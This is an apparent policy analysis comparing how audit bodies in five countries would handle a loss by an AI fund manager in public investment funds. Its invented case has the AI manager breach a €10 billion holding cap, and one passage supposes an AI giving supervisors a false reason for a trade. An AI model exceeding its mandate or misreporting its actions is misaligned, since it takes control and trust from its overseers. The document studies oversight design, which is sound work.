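Audit bodies have examined government algorithms for several years, apparently without any individual being sanctioned. The Dutch audit office, which has no power to punish officials, has done some of the most detailed work. Its 2021 report found that the algorithms it studied could be analysed by auditors and so were not "black boxes". It recommended clear quality requirements, written agreements on how to use algorithms and continuous monitoring.

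INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* notes that audit bodies had few guidelines for auditing algorithms, so the Dutch auditors wrote their own framework. In 2022 they applied it to nine algorithms. One helped send traffic fines to the right address, while others made decisions partly automatically. Six did not meet the basic requirements. The police, for example, did not check for bias in the system they used to predict where crimes would happen.

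The office then looked at AI across central government. According to DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024), 70 organisations told the auditors that they were using or had used 433 AI systems. The auditors found that the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use. In a country with a court of accounts, such a finding would be useful evidence against an official, because it shows which step somebody skipped before any loss occurred.

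The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom also produced a joint white paper, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, first published in 2020. It lists the risks and possible tests at each stage of a system's life, from the project's goals and data to the model's development and its performance in use. None of the five offices is a court of accounts, so the paper explains how to find faults and does not deal with who should pay for them. Its tests would still suit an AI fund manager, although a system that trades would also need checks on its orders and limits.

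Courts of accounts have also examined algorithms in their ordinary audits. In 2017 the French Cour criticised the software that allocated university places, and the government replaced it the following year. In 2024 the Cour reported on AI in the economics and finance ministries. Brazil's Tribunal has surveyed how federal bodies use AI. These audits led to recommendations, but neither institution appears to have fined anyone over an algorithm's decision.

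The nearest thing to a sanction came from a different kind of body, the Dutch privacy regulator. The Dutch tax office had used algorithms to look for fraud among parents who received childcare benefits, and wrongly accused thousands of them in a scandal that brought down the government in 2021. The regulator found the tax office's methods unlawful and discriminatory and fined it €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022. The regulator's annual report for 2023 still said that "very little has changed" in the government's use of algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). Both fines came out of public money and went back to the state, so the officials who had chosen and run the algorithms paid nothing.

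## One AI fund loss under five audit systems

Public funds already use AI in their investment work, mainly to help people decide. The best-documented example is Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the state's oil and gas revenue abroad and was worth more than NOK 21 trillion (about €1.8 trillion) at the end of 2025. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), an arm of the central bank, runs it.

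### What public funds let AI do

NBIM's chief executive told a Norwegian parliamentary committee in May 2026 that all 680 employees used AI every day and more than half wrote their own code. *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global* (Tangen, 2026) reports that the fund's trading costs fell by 30% between 2023 and 2025, equivalent to NOK 4.8 billion, and that AI was a significant part of the reason.

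AI does not yet choose the fund's investments, though software that analyses when to trade comes closest. Stian Kirkeberg, who heads NBIM's work on machine learning, expects AI agents to make limited decisions on their own at some stage, while staff monitor them. But the tools still make errors, fund officials said in Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026). Tangen told the news agency that a long-term investor had less need to automate its decisions than a high-speed trading firm.

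Since 2025 language models have also screened every company on the day it enters the fund's share portfolio, flagging possible links to forced labour, corruption or fraud within 24 hours. NBIM claims it sold several such holdings before other investors reacted, RTÉ reported. Its staff also receive a daily AI assessment of the previous day's investments, according to Chief Investment Officer's *World’s Largest Sovereign Wealth Fund Embeds AI Into Portfolio Management*.

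Other funds seem similarly cautious. The asset manager Invesco interviewed 90 sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) and 54 central banks in 2026. Its *AI in Sovereign Investing* reports that research is by far the most common use of AI, and that far fewer institutions use it to build portfolios or execute trades. One Middle Eastern central bank wanted a system to guide its scenario analysis, but only after a demonstration that it was reliable and secure.

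### The limits on Norway's fund

Norway does not cap how much money the fund can put into one listed company. The finance ministry (Finansdepartementet) sets the outer limits in its *Mandat for forvaltningen av Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2010), last amended in November 2025. Shares must make up between 60% and 80% of the fund, and the fund may own at most 10% of the voting shares in a company, with exceptions for property and renewable energy companies.

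The ministry also limits how far the fund may stray from its benchmark, an index of shares and bonds chosen by the ministry. The central bank must aim to keep the expected "relative volatility" at or below 1.25 percentage points. On the usual statistical assumptions, the fund's return should be within 1.25 points of the benchmark's in about two years out of three. For a fund of NOK 21,000 billion, 1.25 points is about NOK 260 billion.

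The central bank's board adds its own limits in NBIM's *Investment mandate Government Pension Fund Global*. The share portfolio must overlap with the benchmark by at least 60%, and no outside manager may run more than 0.5% of the fund. The board must approve any purchase of unlisted property above US$2.5 billion, but the chief executive can buy listed shares of the same value without its approval.

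If the fund exceeds a limit, the chief executive must tell the board and work out how to return within it in an "appropriate and cost-effective manner". The fund therefore doesn't have to sell at once, possibly at a bad price. The central bank must also inform the ministry of any significant breach. Neither document appears to contain a rule about AI.

### An invented case

The following case is invented. A public fund worth €200 billion, about a ninth of the size of Norway's, lets an AI manager trade listed shares. The mandate caps any single holding at €10 billion. Over nine trading days, the AI manager builds a €14 billion holding in one company. It buys about €1.56 billion a day, so it passes the cap on the seventh day, and the monitoring software sends the head of the fund an alert. He doesn't read it. On the tenth day the shares fall by 10% and the fund loses €1.4 billion, of which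 €0.4 billion falls on the €4 billion above the cap. The fund then sells the excess shares, which makes that part of the loss final.

The head earns €150,000 a year. He is subject to the audit body of whichever country the fund is in, and he is the accounting officer where the law provides for one.

In every country, people inside the fund could know about the loss first, on the seventh day. An audit body would learn of it only if somebody told it, if newspapers reported it, or when its staff next examined the fund. By then the shares would already have fallen.

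**Britain.** The Comptroller and Auditor General would probably qualify his opinion on the regularity of the fund's accounts, because nobody had authorised a holding above €10 billion. If the purchases came early in the financial year, that opinion could be more than a year away. He could start a value-for-money examination sooner, as with the Royal Mail sale, which he reported on within six months. The head would have to explain the unread alert to the Public Accounts Committee, and ministers might dismiss him, but he would not have to repay any of the loss.

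**France.** The Cour des comptes would need to find a serious fault and a significant loss. A single mistake can be a serious fault, so the unread alert might be enough. Whether the loss was significant is harder to judge. The excess cost the fund €0.4 billion, which is 0.2% of its assets but 4% of its yearly income if it normally earns €10 billion a year. French judges have accepted a loss of about 2% of a body's income as significant. They have usually compared losses with budgets or income, which would favour the prosecutor. The fine could not exceed six months' pay, or €75,000. The highest fine in the early cases was €20,000, so the actual fine would probably be much lower than the limit.

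**Italy.** The Corte dei conti might have checked the fund's mandate in advance, but it rules on legality, and a mandate with a sensible cap would have passed. After the loss, a prosecutor would have to prove gross negligence. The cap was clear and precise, as the 2026 definition of gross negligence requires, but the AI manager exceeded it and the head only failed to notice. The case against him would be much stronger if a written rule required him to act on alerts.

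If the judges found him liable, he would owe the lower of two limits: 30% of the €0.4 billion loss on the excess, which is €120 million, or twice his pay, which is €300,000. He would therefore owe €300,000, or 0.075% of the loss. His compulsory insurance might pay it, but the judges could also suspend him from managing public money for up to three years.

*Legge 7 gennaio 2026, n. 1* also makes delay riskier for the prosecutor. The five-year time limit now runs from the harmful event, regardless of when the administration or the Corte learns of it. The exception is intentional concealment, by active conduct or by breaking a duty to inform. If an AI manager gave its supervisors a false reason for a trade, no person would have hidden anything on purpose, so the time limit would probably keep running.

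**Brazil.** One member of the Tribunal de Contas da União could order the fund to stop using the system on the day he heard about the loss. He would probably hear on the tenth day, too late to prevent the first loss but in time to prevent another.

The Tribunal could then order the head to repay €0.4 billion, plus inflation and interest, and add a fine of up to the same amount. It reads the law as requiring only slight carelessness for repayment, but a gross error for the fine. It might well find a gross error if the head ignored the only alert he received that week, though he would have a better defence if he received four hundred a day. His total gross pay over a forty-year career would be €6 million, or 1.5% of the €0.4 billion. The Tribunal could freeze his assets at the start, and could also pursue the supplier if the supplier had profited from the loss.

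**South Africa.** The auditors would probably treat the breach as a material irregularity and give the head 20 working days to respond. He could switch the system off, have the broker block oversized orders, investigate his staff and claim against the supplier. He could recover little else, because the investors who sold the fund the shares did so lawfully. He would owe nothing if he took these steps properly, but if he disobeyed a binding order from the Auditor-General, she could issue a certificate of debt for up to €0.4 billion.

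| Country | How the audit body would probably learn | What it could stop | Most the head could owe | Share of the €0.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Press, or the yearly audit | Nothing | Nothing | 0% |
| France | Referral or audit | Nothing | €75,000 fine | 0.019% |
| Italy | Report to the regional prosecutor | The mandate in advance, if unlawful | €300,000 repayment | 0.075% |
| Brazil | Complaint, press or audit | Further trading, from the day it learns | €0.4 billion repayment and €0.4 billion fine, before interest | 200% |
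| South Africa | Yearly audit | Nothing before the loss | Nothing if he acts on the notice; up to €0.4 billion if he disobeys an order | 0% or 100% |

The maximums differ enormously, but the sums collected would differ much less, because the head cannot pay more than he owns. Even the most successful of these claims would recover very little of the fund's loss.

Lawyers would also dispute the €0.4 billion. If the AI manager had respected the cap, it would presumably have put the other €4 billion into something else. If the rest of the market fell by 4% that day, the money would have lost €0.16 billion anyway, and the breach would have cost only €0.24 billion. The correction would matter in Brazil but change nothing in Italy, where the limit based on pay would still apply.

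### The same loss with no limit broken

If the AI manager instead buys exactly €10 billion of the shares and they fall by 14%, the fund again loses €1.4 billion, but the manager has kept to its mandate.

| Country | What the audit body could still do | Most the head could owe |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Examine value for money and report | Nothing |
| France | Very little, unless the fund counts as a public enterprise and he seriously mismanaged it | Nothing, or €75,000 in that exception |
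| Italy | Examine how officials carried out the decision, but not the choice of shares | Nothing, unless he broke another clear rule |
| Brazil | Allege uneconomic management | €2.8 billion on paper, before interest |
| South Africa | Very little, because a bad investment alone is not a material irregularity | Nothing |

British auditors lose the least power in this version. They could no longer qualify their opinion on regularity, but they could still ask why the board allowed 5% of the fund to go into one company and whether anyone had tested the system in a falling market.

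The French prosecutor would lose the main charge because it requires a broken rule, and could not easily prove that the loss was certain until the fund sold the shares.

In Brazil the maximum is higher, because the Tribunal could in theory claim the whole €1.4 billion and fine him as much again. In the Pasadena case it compared the price paid with a lower valuation. It could not do that here, because a fund that buys listed shares in the normal way pays the market price, so it has not overpaid on the day of the purchase. The Tribunal would have to argue that the fund had taken too much risk, which is much closer to judging the investment itself.

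Some of these bodies' powers also depend on whether a breach happens to lose money. If the AI manager had broken the cap and the shares had risen by 10%, the fund would have gained €0.4 billion on the excess. An Italian prosecutor would have no loss to claim. The French Cour could still fine a manager who committed spending without authority, but only a month's pay, €12,500 in this case. South Africa's auditors could act if the breach was likely to cause a loss, and a British auditor could still report the irregularity. The fund would have the same fault in its controls as if it had lost money, but its managers would have little reason to look for it.

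### Reviewing the mandate and changes to the model

Prior review is too slow for trades, but a reviewer could check the mandate before the fund starts and check each important change to the AI model afterwards.

Norway already supervises its fund in a similar way, though through the finance ministry rather than the audit body. The board must normally show the ministry its risk limits at least three weeks before adopting them. The ministry must also approve the method for calculating relative volatility, so the fund cannot make itself look safer by changing the formula. *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, 2025) describes the underlying principle that parliament endorses the decisions that matter most for risk and return, while managers make individual investments close to the markets.

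A figure from the Norwegian parliament supports this division. According to *Innst. 418 S*, about 97% of the fund's value comes from the money the state paid in and the return on the ministry's benchmark, and only a small part comes from the managers' own choices. But this fund has to stay close to an index. An AI manager with a looser mandate could affect a fund's value much more.

In the invented case, a review of the mandate could have prevented the breach if the reviewer had asked how the fund would enforce its €10 billion cap. A broker's block on oversized orders would have saved €0.4 billion. A cap on the money the AI manages would have saved more. Norway limits each outside manager to 0.5% of the country's fund. The same limit in the invented fund would have given the AI manager at most €1 billion, so it could not have lost €1.4 billion on shares.

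Reviewing model changes is harder. If a supplier updates its model every month and each review takes sixty days, the fund will always be about two versions behind and may lack a security fix. If the fund may install urgent fixes first and seek approval later, the supplier has a reason to call every update urgent. The reviewer would also need staff who can test a model, or its approval would do little except protect officials after a loss.

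One workable rule is to review a new version only if it can do something the old one could not, such as trade derivatives or place larger orders, or if it fails a fixed set of tests that the old version passed. The fund would run the tests itself and keep the results for the auditors. The rule would miss changes in behaviour that the tests did not cover.

### A power to suspend the AI manager

Suspension here means that the system places no new orders and people take over. It does not mean selling what the system has bought.

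Speed is the main argument for giving somebody this power. If the head had read his alert and stopped the system at the end of the seventh day, the holding would have been €10.89 billion, and the loss on the excess would have been €89 million instead of €400 million. NBIM already checks new investments daily, so a fund could probably find such a breach by the next morning, and comparing a holding with a cap does not require AI.

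A wrongful halt also costs money. Suppose a false alarm stops the system for two weeks, leaves €2 billion in cash, and the market rises by 1%. The fund misses a €20 million gain. In the invented case, a halt on the seventh day would have saved €311 million, so on these numbers halting is worthwhile if at least one alarm in fifteen is genuine. The case for halting is weaker if the AI manager also uses derivatives to protect the fund from falling prices, because those contracts expire and nobody may be ready to renew them.

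There are several candidates for holding the power:

| Who can suspend | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's risk staff | They see the trades and can act within minutes | They work for the head, who may not want to admit a failure |
| The finance ministry | It answers to parliament for the fund | Ministers could use a halt to influence investments |
| The audit body | It is independent of both | It usually learns late, and it would later have to audit its own decision |
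| An automatic trigger | It acts at once and nobody has to be brave | It can only react to what its designers foresaw |

Norway shows the difficulty with giving a ministry the power to switch off the AI manager. The finance ministry is formally responsible for managing the fund, according to NBIM's *Government Pension Fund Global Annual Report 2025*, but the ministry's mandate requires the central bank to make investment decisions independently of it. A minister with that power could switch off the AI manager just before it sold shares in a company the government wanted to help.

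An audit body would be better suited to a second stage. The risk staff could halt the system for a few days, and the auditors could decide whether the fund had fixed the fault before the system restarted. But the auditors would then share responsibility for the restart. Italian critics see the same problem in a court that advises officials and later judges them.

Whoever has the power to halt trading needs protection for using it in good faith, or letting the system trade will be the safer choice for them. A law could excuse careless halts but not careless failures to halt, similar to the distinction Italy's suspension of liability made between official acts and omissions. Such a law might also lead to too many halts.

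### Liability for deploying the system or failing to supervise it

If a rule required the head of the fund or a deputy to respond within an hour to every alert about a broken limit, judges would have a clear breach to look for.

If the rule only required him to open the alert, he could comply without acting on it, so the fund should record what he did. Alerts about broken limits should reach him separately from routine ones.

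The main argument against personal liability is that it may keep funds from using a good AI system. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that the head will face the largest Brazilian order. On paper, his expected loss is €800,000 a year, more than five times his pay. In Italy the same chance would give an expected loss of €300. He could not pay the Brazilian sum, so the real threat is bankruptcy, but that would still give him a strong reason to keep human traders even if they did worse. The Italian risk would hardly affect his decision.

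South Africa's system of notices avoids much of this problem. But an AI manager can lose a great deal before anybody sends a notice, and the system gives the head little reason to test the AI beforehand.

### Compulsory reporting to parliament

Norway's finance ministry requires the central bank to report publicly on its use of the fund's limits within two months of the end of each half-year, and meets the bank at least once a quarter. A fund with an AI manager could also list every broken limit, halt, important model change and human override in these reports. Parliament would then learn of breaches that made money, which a court that deals only with losses would never see.

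The list would have to be compulsory, because managers tend to report what went well. In his May statement to parliament, Tangen reported the productivity gains from AI and the savings on trading. The only risks he described from the technology itself were cybersecurity and other security threats. He did not mention the errors that had kept the fund from letting AI agents make decisions, although officials had discussed them at a public seminar six weeks earlier.

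With half-yearly reports, the public might not read about a breach in early January until the end of August. But immediate publication could be worse. In the invented case, the fund had to sell €3.6 billion of shares after the fall, and other investors could have sold first if they had known. Each further fall of 1% would have cost the fund €36 million. The fund could instead tell the ministry and the audit body at once, in confidence, and publish the breach when it had finished selling. That delay would also give ministers time to prepare a defence, so the audit body should decide how long it lasts.
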